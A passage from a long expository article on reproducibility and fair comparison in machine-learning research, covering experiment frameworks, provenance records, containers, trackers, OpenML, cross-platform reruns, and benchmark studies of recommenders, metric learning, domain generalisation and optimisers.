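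The 39.2% figure is only a rough guide to how many authors documented their libraries. Authors who package their code can list the libraries in the package files instead, so some of the remaining repositories did have a list. But a list doesn't have to include version numbers, and many of those that Sounack and colleagues found in medical repositories had none. The survey also used the 2025 state of the repositories, so its count includes files that authors added after publication.

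Automatic tests, which check that parts of a program still work as intended, were rare at all three conferences. Sounack and colleagues found them in 3.9% of the repositories they examined. Some testing tools first install the program in an empty environment, which reveals any library the authors forgot to list. Wolter and Veeramacheneni accept that testing a whole training run is slow and that its random results are hard to check. They would concentrate on testing the code that prepares the data, because the training code mostly comes from large libraries whose developers already test it.

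### Recording one run

An experiment framework can capture most of what the researcher forgot, if she uses it for every run.

Before training starts, the framework resolves the configuration. Values in the configuration file override the program's defaults, and values typed on the command line override both. The framework saves the result with the run, here a learning rate of 0.01. Saving only the original file would preserve the wrong value. Hydra, a popular configuration tool, works this way. But a constant such as PPO's epsilon would be missing from the saved configuration unless the programmer had made it a setting.

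Most researchers track their code with Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Each stored version, or commit, has an identifier computed from its contents. If the researcher has edited the code since the last commit, that commit's identifier doesn't match the code she ran. A framework can block the run or save the changed lines as a patch, but an ordinary patch leaves out new files that she hasn't added to Git.

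Datasets are usually too large for Git, so the framework computes a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of a file. If someone removes one scan from the folder, the hash changes. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2025) describes LOCALIZE, a framework for research on locating devices by radio signals, which uses a tool called DVC to do this. Git tracks the code and settings, and DVC tracks the matching data.

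DVC also addresses the problem of the forgotten cropping script by having the researcher divide her experiment into stages, such as preparing the images, splitting them, training and reporting. For each stage, she declares the command, input files, settings and output files. DVC works out the order, runs each stage as a separate process, and reuses a stage's stored outputs if nothing it depends on has changed. The stages can exchange data only through the declared files, so a value left in memory by an earlier experiment can't affect the result. LOCALIZE also saves the split, so every method trains and tests on the same examples. These measures don't cover any cropping she does by hand before the first stage.

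Finally, an experiment tracker gives the run an identifier and stores everything under it, along with the seed, the environment and the scores. The record of where a result came from is its provenance. For the Friday run it might look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Code | Commit 4f2a91c and a patch of one changed line |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.01 (command line), batch size 128 (file), 30 passes (default) |
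| Data | Hash of the image folder and hash of the cropped images |
| Split | List of the images in each set |
| Environment | Container image, GPU model and driver version |
| Seed | 17 |
| Position in the search | Run 20 of 20 |
| Result | 91.2% |

Aloqalaa and colleagues list similar things to preserve, plus a tagged release, which marks the version of the code that belongs to the paper.

### Lists, recipes and images

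The software environment is harder to preserve because a typical program depends on dozens of libraries, which depend on others. If a researcher lists only the libraries' names, the package manager installs whatever versions are current that day. Listing exact versions of the libraries the researcher chose is better, but the package manager may still install newer versions of their dependencies. A lock file records the exact version of every library, including indirect dependencies, but it usually doesn't cover the operating system.

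A container packages a program with its libraries and system files. In Docker, the best-known container software, people often confuse the Dockerfile with the image. The Dockerfile is a short text file of instructions for building the environment, and the image is the resulting snapshot of all the files. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a five-line Dockerfile that starts from a small Python 3.13 image and installs the libraries on a list. If the list doesn't specify versions, someone who builds the image next year will get the versions current then. The starting image may also have changed, because "Python 3.13" covers many minor releases.

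Malka and colleagues distinguish three ways rebuilding an image can succeed. The new image can match the old one bit for bit, it can contain the same software in the same versions, or the build can merely finish without an error. A build that finishes without an error therefore doesn't show that the team has recreated the original environment.

Keeping a container image avoids rebuilding it, but someone has to go on storing it, and images are large, difficult to inspect or update, and usually work on only one type of processor. A container also depends on the machine it runs on. It uses that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, and GPU programs need the machine's GPU driver as well.

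### The same run a year later

Suppose another team tries to repeat the Friday run a year later on a computer with a newer GPU. If everything is still available, the team fetches the recorded commit, applies the patch, downloads the images and compares their hash with the recorded one. It then starts the container and trains the network with the saved settings and seed.

The download may fail because the university has deleted the folder. If the folder still exists but its contents have changed, the hash will no longer match, but nobody can reconstruct the old images from a hash. The researcher also needed to archive a copy of the images.

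A team that has the recipe but not the container image depends on outside servers still offering the same software. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 Android packages that had previously rebuilt exactly. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the packages that did build, 94% still matched the originals bit for bit. The 94% doesn't carry over to neural networks, because building an app involves no training on a GPU. But machine-learning software also comes from public servers and can disappear from them in the same way.

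*Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) reports similar trouble with machine-learning research code. Only 13 of its 39 cases, each based on a fixed old version of a repository, ran well enough for the planned tests. Limited repairs raised the number to 24. The other 15 may have worked when their authors published them.

Rebuilding the software environment can make some old programs run again, but not others. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes automatically built containers for Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Notebooks from two projects, gpax and mofax, had failed because their libraries wouldn't install, but ran to the end in the containers. For a third project, pymCADRE, the libraries installed but the notebook stopped with a file-permission error. A fourth still had a syntax error,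 because a container doesn't correct the code inside it.

Hardware is another obstacle because the old version of PyTorch in the container may not support the team's new GPU. The team can install a newer version, but PyTorch's documentation, quoted by Wolter and Veeramacheneni, doesn't guarantee the same results across releases or platforms. The team can also look for an old GPU if it knows which one it needs, but only 8.4% of the repositories that Sounack and colleagues studied stated their hardware requirements. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) points out that artefacts that rely on unusual hardware can be used only for a limited time, and that most other software also decays unless somebody maintains it.

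The team may not even be able to find the record of the run. Neptune, a hosted experiment tracker, claimed on its website to have more than 60,000 AI researchers as users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sinha and Forde (2020) had included it in a guide to tools for reproducible research. OpenAI later bought the company, and Neptune gave users of the hosted service three months to export their data. The service closed on 6 March 2026. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company permanently deleted all the runs, settings, scores and files stored there. Researchers who exported their records still have them, but links from papers to runs on Neptune no longer work. MLflow, an open-source tracker, can run on a researcher's own computer, which avoids this risk but makes the researcher responsible for backups.

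### Trackers and platforms

A tracker such as MLflow mainly records what happens when researchers run their own code. It stores the learning rate if the program logs it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the data by hand.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, want conference reviewers to compare the logs from such tools with the submitted paper. Companies that can't release their code could often still release a log. A log of the whole training run makes it harder to report a score that no experiment produced. But Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully rule out leakage, manipulated data or a program that looks up the right answers by example ID. If a researcher ran 20 trials and submitted only the log of the best one, it also wouldn't reveal the other 19.

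Experiment platforms control more of the experiment. Code Ocean, for example, stores the code, data and environment together and runs them on its own servers, so readers don't have to install anything. As with Neptune, this works only as long as the service exists.

### OpenML's shared tasks

OpenML, a free platform, controls how researchers test a method. *OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the platform's first ten years. The platform divides an experiment into four parts. A dataset holds the examples. A task specifies what to predict from them and fixes the split into training and test sets. A flow describes the algorithm, its settings and the libraries it needs. A run contains a flow's predictions on a task.

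The researcher's own computer downloads the task, trains the model and uploads the predictions. OpenML's server then calculates the scores. Two researchers who use the same task therefore get the same data split and the same scoring code, which removes two of the problems described in earlier sections. Researchers can also group tasks into a benchmark suite. The best-known suite, OpenML-CC18, has 72 classification tasks.

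Because training happens on the user's computer, the OpenML server can't check that the predictions came from the stated flow, or that the model wasn't trained on the test answers. OpenML can automatically rebuild some models, such as those from scikit-learn, from their descriptions, but it can't yet do this reliably for a researcher's own program.

OpenML itself has had to deal with software decay. A container may still run but fail to download data because the server's interface has changed. Bischl and colleagues see two solutions: put the data inside the container, or keep the server compatible with old programs forever. OpenML kept its server compatible for a while, then stopped because it was too much work for volunteers. Putting the data in the container seems safer when the data is small enough and free to share.

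Few researchers use the part of OpenML that records experiments. Bischl and colleagues examined 1,528 papers that cited OpenML up to 2024. Of these, 73.8% used its datasets and 12.7% used its benchmark suites, but fewer than 2% uploaded results. Researchers get little credit for uploading, and they first have to link every result to a task and a flow. The share of all machine-learning papers that upload results to OpenML must be much smaller, because the sample included only papers that cited it.

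### Method libraries

A method library controls the implementation. Elliot, a library for recommender systems, runs a whole comparison from one configuration file, which specifies how to filter and split the data, which methods and hyperparameters to use, and how to score the methods. Two teams that use the same version and the same file will run the same code for ItemKNN, a nearest-neighbour method. They still won't know whether another paper's code defined "nearest neighbours" the same way.

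LOCALIZE does something similar for a much narrower field, with five prepared datasets and ready-made experiments. Users can add their own stages, but Strnad and colleagues leave them responsible for any nondeterminism in the code they add.

### Which causes do these mechanisms address?

The table lists the causes of irreproducible or misleading results described so far. "None" means no mechanism in these frameworks reliably removes the cause, although a good record may help someone notice it.

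| Cause | Mechanism | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Settings changed on the command line | Resolved configuration saved with the run | Settings that the program never mentions |
| Defaults hidden in a library | Locked library versions | Another team's reimplementation may use other defaults |
| Uncommitted code | Commit identifier and patch | New files that Git doesn't track |
| Changed dataset | Hash, plus an archived copy | A hash alone can't restore the data |
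| Forgotten preprocessing | Declared stages with saved inputs and outputs | Changes made by hand before the first stage |
| Different training and test split | Saved split or shared task | Splits that themselves cause leakage |
| New library versions | Lock file or container image | Deleted packages and images |
| Unknown random seed | Seed saved with the run | The result may hold only for that seed |
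| Varying order of additions on a GPU | Deterministic settings, where available | Other hardware or versions may give other results |
| Different scoring code | Evaluation harness or scoring on a shared server | Different versions or options |
| Different implementations of a baseline | Method library | The library's version may differ from the original method |
| Unreported tuning trials | Tracker that logs every run | Researchers may share only the best run |
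| Different GPU or driver | **None**; a log can only record them | The team may not be able to get the old hardware |
| Retired service | **None**; researchers have to keep their own copies | Links and records disappear |
| Too few runs or test questions | **None**; software can repeat runs, but somebody has to ask for them | A lucky result repeats exactly |
| Data leakage | **None** for most types; pipelines prevent some | The inflated score repeats exactly |
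| Code that differs from the paper | **None**; the record preserves the code as it is | Readers trust the description |
| Conclusion broader than the data | **None** | The method fails on other data |

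## Do frameworks make experiments repeatable in practice?

Even an experiment framework with all the right features may not help if it doesn't support the experiment's programming language or if researchers work around it. Few studies have tested how often frameworks make experiments repeatable. The main direct tests, which ran the same experiments on several platforms or in several software environments, cover only 22 experiments in total.

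### Scoring platforms by their features

Isdahl and Gundersen (2019), in *Out-of-the-Box Reproducibility*, identified the features a machine-learning platform needs to make results reproducible, then surveyed the platforms of the time and scored them on those features. BEAT and FloydHub came out best, with CodaLab and Kaggle close behind. The most widely used platforms, those of the big technology companies, scored poorly.

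A list of features can't show whether anyone gets the same result, so for the thesis behind the survey, *Investigating the Reproducibility Support of Machine Learning Platforms*, Isdahl also ran a simple classification experiment on some of the top-ranked platforms. They mostly performed as their scores suggested, but Isdahl couldn't fully assess BEAT, one of the two leaders, because of access problems. FloydHub, the other leader, has since closed, while Kaggle is still running.

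Developers also tend to test how convenient their own frameworks are to use. Strnad and colleagues graded LOCALIZE and five other platforms against requirements they had drawn up themselves, then counted how much code a researcher has to edit to change an experiment. LOCALIZE needed fewer edits than two of the alternatives for changes that its ready-made parts covered, and took about as long to run. These comparisons don't show that another team could get the same results from an experiment.

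### One experiment on four platforms

In *Do machine learning platforms provide out-of-the-box reproducibility?*, Gundersen, Shamsaliei and Isdahl (2021) trained a program to recognise handwritten digits and ran the experiment 20 times on four platforms. The code and data were the same everywhere, but the hardware and supporting software differed, according to Gundersen's lecture slides, *Making Your Research Reproducible*. The team ran the experiment both with and without a fixed random seed. Strnad and colleagues report that the results differed significantly between the four platforms, and that no platform in the study had every feature on the team's list.

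This doesn't show that the platforms' own software was at fault, because each platform also had its own hardware and library versions. A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. If a fixed seed makes the runs on each platform nearly identical, even a gap of a few images between platforms will be significant.

Containers should remove some of this variation by giving every machine the same libraries. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) tested containers with three small example programs: one that recognises handwritten digits, one that judges whether film reviews are positive, and one that detects credit-card fraud. They set all three to run deterministically and ran each five times in each of four containers on 13 kinds of processor, giving 780 results. The digit program scored above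 99% on every run, but the accuracy of each of the other two varied by more than 6%.

Part of this came from a bug in the version of NVIDIA's cuDNN library that the TensorFlow team had included in its published containers. The bug made the film-review program give different results from run to run on GPUs. NVIDIA had fixed it in June 2021, but a container released in July 2022 still had it. When Coakley and colleagues rebuilt one of the containers with a newer cuDNN, all three programs became deterministic.

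The 6% is the gap between the best and worst of 52 combinations of container and processor, so two combinations chosen at random would usually differ by less. Coakley and colleagues also didn't compare competing methods, so their test can't show how often a change of machine would reverse a ranking. The variation matters most to researchers who copy a baseline's score from a paper and compare it with a score from their own computer. They can avoid the problem by running both methods in the same environment. Coakley and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison in several environments, much as analytical chemists test a procedure in at least eight laboratories.

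### Eighteen published experiments on four systems

Costa, Barbosa and Cunha (2025) built SciRep, a platform that detects which languages and libraries an experiment needs, puts everything in a container and packages it so that anyone with Docker can run it by opening one file. In *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments*, they tried to run other people's published experiments and compared SciRep with Code Ocean and two academic platforms, RenkuLab and Whole Tale.

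The team collected 28 experiments. Ten came from conferences on databases and software engineering, 15 from the public archive Zenodo and three from papers about earlier tools. Four turned out to be software packages with no results to reproduce, and six lacked code or data. The team tried the remaining 18 on all four platforms:

| Outcome | Code Ocean | RenkuLab | Whole Tale | SciRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
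| Ran successfully | 11 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Language or compiler not supported | 1 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Python version not supported | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Database not supported | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code crashed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the failures on the other three platforms happened because the platform did not support something the experiment needed, not because the experiment was faulty. The two experiments that failed in SciRep also failed on every other platform. One was missing some Java code, and the other needed Python 3.5, which no longer works with several of the packages involved. All 16 experiments that ran in SciRep gave the published results, which is good evidence that a container can reproduce old results if the code and data are complete.

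The test is much weaker evidence that SciRep is better than its rivals, because SciRep's developers ran it. SciRep supports every language in the test set, and its developers could add another when needed, but they had to use the other platforms as they were. Many of the experiments came with poor instructions, so the team had to guess which libraries to install. People do this better on a platform they know well, and may try harder when it is their own.

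Whole Tale's result looks especially doubtful. Fifteen of its 17 failures involved experiments written at least partly in Python, and Costa and colleagues say it supports Python in notebooks, so starting the programs from a notebook might have got some of them to run. In an earlier study by the same team, Whole Tale, Code Ocean and RenkuLab each reproduced all three experiments tried. Whole Tale reproduced only one of 18 this time, so its success rate clearly depends heavily on which experiments the testers choose.

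The lead over Code Ocean is also less certain than the gap between 89% and 61% suggests. SciRep ran everything that Code Ocean ran, plus five more experiments. If each platform were equally likely to win whenever their results differed, one of them would win all five about 6% of the time. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and have published their materials so that others can check the failures. But SciRep has no user interface yet, so the test can't show how well ordinary researchers would do with it.

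No platform could have helped with the six experiments that lacked code or data. The team had looked at 80 conference papers to find its ten conference experiments, and only 51 of those papers linked to any code.

### When researchers override the defaults

A framework that works for its developers may work less well for everyone else. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of using beNNch, a framework that measures how fast supercomputers can simulate networks of brain cells. beNNch stored base configurations centrally so that everyone could start from the same settings, but researchers typically overrode them on whichever machine they were using, then kept changing them between benchmarks. Anyone who wanted to repeat a benchmark had to ask the person who ran it for the settings. Each researcher also had to set up the software environment,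 because beNNch didn't manage it.

The pandemic showed how much beNNch relied on conversation. Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, working from home, tried to repeat existing benchmarks. In several cases they got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications, and finding the small differences responsible sometimes took months. Vogelsang and colleagues think people in the same building would have solved these problems much faster, though they admit they have no hard proof.

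They helped to develop the framework they are criticising, which makes their account more credible. But they are proposing a successor, and the old version's faults help to justify it. Speed is also harder to reproduce than most results because it depends directly on the hardware.

In the new design, a research group keeps one base configuration for each common benchmark. Researchers specify only the values they want to change and inherit the rest. All configurations go into a shared store, and an automated service runs the benchmarks, so the settings are no longer kept in somebody's private account. This seems a sensible response, because researchers will change the defaults and the shared store lets others see what they changed.

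Recommender research has many frameworks, and papers don't always name one. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, examined 50 papers from the 2020 to 2025 reproducibility tracks of RecSys, the field's main conference. The papers used 24 frameworks a total of 53 times, most often Elliot, RecBole and Cornac, but a "non-trivial number" named none. Without a name, readers can't tell which version of a baseline the researchers ran. The version can matter even for a simple method like ItemKNN, where results from RecBole and LensKit at first differed by 18%.

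Twenty-nine of the 50 papers also didn't report how they split the data, although a few of these, such as surveys, may have had nothing to split. All 50 come from a track devoted to reproducibility, so ordinary papers probably report less.

These papers can't show whether frameworks help with exact reruns, because few of them attempted one. Said and Bellogín list 17 papers that each set out to repeat a single earlier study. Only one kept all the original methods, datasets and measures, and it added three more measures.

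Many researchers don't use reproducibility platforms. Costa and colleagues surveyed 102 researchers, and only 13 had used such a tool to save and reproduce an experiment. The sample is a rough guide at best, since 38 replies came from a pool of 700 conference authors and the rest through social media and personal contacts.

### Checking a library against the original papers

A method library can run without errors on every machine and still implement a method incorrectly. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in their own library of 27 methods for algorithmic recourse, which tell people what they could change to get a different decision from a program, such as how much debt to pay off before reapplying for a loan. They repeated as many as they could of the experiments supporting the main claims in each method's original paper. They had the original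 code and data for 18 of the methods.

For three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace, the team verified every numerical claim it tested. It rated most of the claims for the other methods "partially verified", which covers a wide range of outcomes. For 15 methods, the team's logs say how many individual results came within 15% of the published ones. Added up, these come to 517 of 725 values, or 71%. Here are six of the 15:

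| Method | Values within 15% | Where the main differences were |
|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 | None |
| APAS | 57 of 58 | One figure for how many features a person must change |
| Argumentative Ensembling | 170 of 198 | Simplicity scores on one dataset |
| ROAR | 36 of 72 | Cost of the recommended changes |
| DiverseDist | 57 of 132 | Size of the recommended changes, and running time |
| Growing Spheres | 1 of 4 | How many features a person must change |

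Not every mismatch is a fault in the library. Running times depend on the computer, and if the published value is zero, any other value fails the 15% test. Ahmed and colleagues also report a continuous measure of disagreement,

CV* = (1 + 1/4n) s/|m|,

where n is the number of values, s is their standard deviation and m is their mean. For one published value a and one new value b, this works out at 1.591 × |a − b|/|a + b|. The single APAS mismatch was 0.068 instead of 0.093, which gives 0.247. If one value is zero, the result is always 1.591, however small the other value is. Five of the logs give exactly this figure as their largest disagreement, so some of the worst-looking mismatches may be between zero and something close to zero.

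The other 12 methods have no such count. Some had no public code or data, two were written in a programming language that the library couldn't use, and one paper showed its results only in graphs. The team tested several of these methods on small artificial examples to check that they behaved as described. Such a test can reveal a gross error, but it is little evidence that the library would reproduce a paper's results.

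A full match would show only that the library agrees with the paper, which may be wrong, as in the civil-war studies. Other libraries should still check their results against published ones. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two earlier recourse libraries did not do this systematically, so their users had to take every baseline on trust.

### A trial that would settle the question

The evidence that frameworks help is strongest for rerunning experiments. When the code and data are complete and the platform supports them, a container will usually run an old experiment and give the published result. There is no good evidence that results will agree across platforms, and some evidence that they won't. Most frameworks never test correctness, and Ahmed and colleagues' checks are only as reliable as the papers they compare against.

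None of these studies shows how much adopting a framework affects reproducibility. Comparing papers whose authors used a framework with papers whose authors didn't would not isolate the effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. Careful researchers are probably more likely to use a framework, and their work might be easier to reproduce even without one. Experiments that need private data or unusual hardware are hard both to reproduce and to put on a platform. The comparison could also make frameworks look less effective than they are, because a complete record makes mistakes easier to find. And when papers don't name their framework, readers can't tell which group they belong to.

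A randomised trial would avoid these problems. Research groups about to start a new project would be randomly assigned either to use a particular framework or to work as they normally do. All groups would have to hand over their code and data at the end, since otherwise the trial might only measure the benefit of sharing. A year later, independent teams would try to reproduce each result on different computers, without contacting the authors and within a fixed time, say 40 hours. The authors would state in advance how close a result must be to count as the same.

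If half of the ordinary experiments succeeded and the framework raised this to 70%, the number needed in each group for 80% power would be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.2² ≈ 90.

That means 180 experiments and up to 7,200 hours of work, or about four years for one person. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 380 experiments in each group. Experiments from the same laboratory would count for less than the same number from different laboratories, because colleagues share habits.

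To test correctness as well, other teams could write their own programs for a random sample of the experiments. The analysis should also count every research group in the half of the trial it was assigned to, even if its members ignored the framework or overrode its settings. Experience with beNNch suggests that many researchers would do this, and a framework that works only when everyone follows the rules may not help much in practice.

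## Do shared benchmarks make comparisons fairer?

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods run in the same framework on the same data, because the researchers may have tuned one more carefully. Shared benchmarks make this easier to correct, since somebody with no stake in either method can tune both with equal care. But every comparison that uses a benchmark depends on its choice of tasks, its bugs and its maintainers.

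### Two hundred settings against one

Suppose methods A and B from the hypothetical paper are equally good when properly tuned. Across reasonable combinations of hyperparameters, both methods' scores follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the defaults give an average score. If the researchers try 200 combinations for A but run B only at its defaults, A's best score will on average be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so A will beat B by about 5.5 points.

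Unlike a lucky seed, a good setting improves the score itself, so A will keep its lead however many new seeds anyone tries. Program A does outperform program B as tested, but it would be wrong to conclude that A is the better method. Trying just 20 combinations of settings for B and keeping the best would recover about 3.7 of the 5.5 points.

### Neural recommenders against nearest neighbours

By 2019, neural networks dominated research on recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) checked in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* whether these networks were better than simple methods such as ItemKNN. The team found 18 relevant papers from four leading conferences and could get working code and at least one original dataset for seven. They ran those seven with their published settings and tuned each simple method with 35 search trials.

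The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. In one test, each program had to put an item that a person had liked in its top five. On a set of product reviews, a neural method called CMN did this 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everybody worked 54% of the time. The seventh neural method, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple ones, but on some measures it was no better than a well-tuned linear model from 2011. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural ones.

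The original papers often used poorly tuned baselines or didn't report how the baselines were tuned. Two also used the test set to decide how long to train their own method. Later papers used one of these two methods, NCF, as a baseline, so beating it proved little.

The first study, by contrast, slightly favours the simple methods, because it compares each neural method with the best of several simple ones. On one dataset, NCF scored only slightly lower than the best simple method (0.7024 against 0.7105). There is strong evidence that most of these neural methods were no clear improvement, but weaker evidence that they were worse.

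Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) cite the first study as one reason for building *Elliot*, a recommender framework that can tune any of its 50 methods. A researcher can still list 200 combinations of settings for a new method and one for the baseline, but anyone who reads the configuration file will see the difference.

### Thirteen years of metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so a program can find other photos of the same kind of bird or the same product. Many papers claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006.

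Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its code for one old method used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. For another, the triplet loss, the code set a threshold to 1, although the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later authors copied the scores instead of running the baselines themselves. One widely cited paper also used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any training on the bird photos, its network scored 48.7%, compared with 41.1% for theirs.

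Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network, tried 50 combinations of settings for each, and then trained each method ten times with its best combination. Unlike most earlier papers, they chose the settings without looking at the test set. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same class.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
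| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The paper calls the trend from 2006 to 2019 relatively flat. That fits the results on the bird dataset, where the contrastive loss ranked first, but on the car and product datasets the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points, well outside the margin of error.

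Identical conditions can also favour some methods over others. FastAP did badly with the standard batch of 32 images, but with a batch of 256 it did about as well as the other methods on the bird dataset.

### One point in domain generalisation

Domain generalisation means training classifiers to work on unfamiliar kinds of data, for example to recognise objects in sketches after learning from photos, paintings and cartoons. The basic approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and minimises the average error.

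For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a benchmark suite called DomainBed and used it to compare ERM with 13 more specialised algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant.

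How the settings were chosen mattered more than which algorithm was used. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using data from the test domain, the average for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the baseline, rose by 2.3 points. Researchers who tuned their own algorithm this way, but tuned the baseline without test-domain data, could therefore report a solid gain even if their algorithm was no better.

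Most of the specialised algorithms behave like ERM when an extra term is set to zero, so with careful tuning they should at least match it. The study doesn't rule out better algorithms, but a new one now has to beat a strong baseline.

### A faster optimiser or a slow baseline?

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, and researchers have claimed in many papers that their own optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

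*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists seven papers that took settings from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for alternative optimizers.

The team compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, it changed one setting at a time until no change improved the results. This took too much computation for the largest models, so the team extrapolated their settings from the smaller ones. It measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given prediction error, divided by the amount the other optimiser needed. No speedup exceeded about 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the highest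 were only about 1.1.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. When they used theoretical rules to adjust each optimiser's settings to model size, three newer optimisers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished.

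Although Wen and colleagues designed their study to correct unequal tuning, they may have undertuned the new methods. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. But the two groups also trained their models on different amounts of text. The figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount for their size, while Qiu and colleagues used roughly the amount that makes best use of a given computing budget. Nobody has yet settled which difference matters more.

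Speedups are also hard to measure because the error falls so slowly with more computation. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that the error L is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. This gives

dC/C = −20 dL/L,

so a 2% difference in error corresponds to roughly 40% in computation. A small fault in tuning can therefore create or hide a speedup of 1.4.

### AlgoPerf, a contest with fixed rules

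AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, holds nearly everything constant except the optimiser. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which describes the benchmark's design, warns entrants that they may have to think harder about tuning than inventors of optimisers usually do. Distributed Shampoo won the track of the first contest in which organisers sampled settings from a range that entrants specified. Schedule-Free AdamW won the other track, which allowed no outside tuning.

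*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 further entries under the stricter rules. Each had to train nine networks on the same four GPUs, for tasks ranging from translation to predicting the properties of molecules. Only the batch size could differ between tasks. An entry's score depends on how long it takes to reach a target on each task compared with the fastest entry, and it scores nothing on a task if it misses the target.

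An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. The second-place entry was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW. But it phased the average in over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry that did use the average came twelfth.

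Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of four optimisers to measure how much each one depends on tuning. In the table, a speed of 1 means that an optimiser reached the target exactly when the time ran out, on average over the nine tasks.

| Optimiser | Speed with one setting for all tasks | Speed with the best setting for each task | Combinations averaging 0.2 or less |
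|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly faster than Muon if the user needs one setting for every task, but Muon is much faster if the user can tune it for each task. Tuning all the optimisers equally therefore doesn't produce a single fair ranking, because the ranking depends on how much tuning they get. The middle column is probably too high for all four, because it uses the best of 100 runs on each task and some of those runs will have been lucky.

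Two of the report's authors, Ahmed Khaled and Alice Yang, helped invent the winning optimiser. Fixed rules and public code limit how much this could matter. A larger weakness is that entrants knew all nine tasks and could choose settings that suited those tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how the organisers of the first contest guarded against this by adding randomly chosen variants of the known tasks.

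### How COCO compares optimisation algorithms

Researchers who invent a search algorithm often also choose the functions used to test it, according to *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020). Many popular test functions have their lowest point in the middle of the permitted region. An algorithm that tends to drift towards the middle will get very good results on these functions even if it doesn't search well.

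*The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023) tests algorithms for this bias by moving a function's lowest point and comparing the errors before and after. The ratio of the two errors should be near 1, and the paper counts an average ratio above 10 as proof of bias. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026) applies the same test to algorithms written by language models. It also runs them on a function that returns random numbers, where a fair algorithm has no reason to prefer any part of the region. Of 312 such algorithms, 36 could not run with 30 variables because their code was written for exactly five.

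Benchmark designers avoid the problem by shifting and often rotating the functions. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) uses

g(x) = f(M(x − o) + x*),

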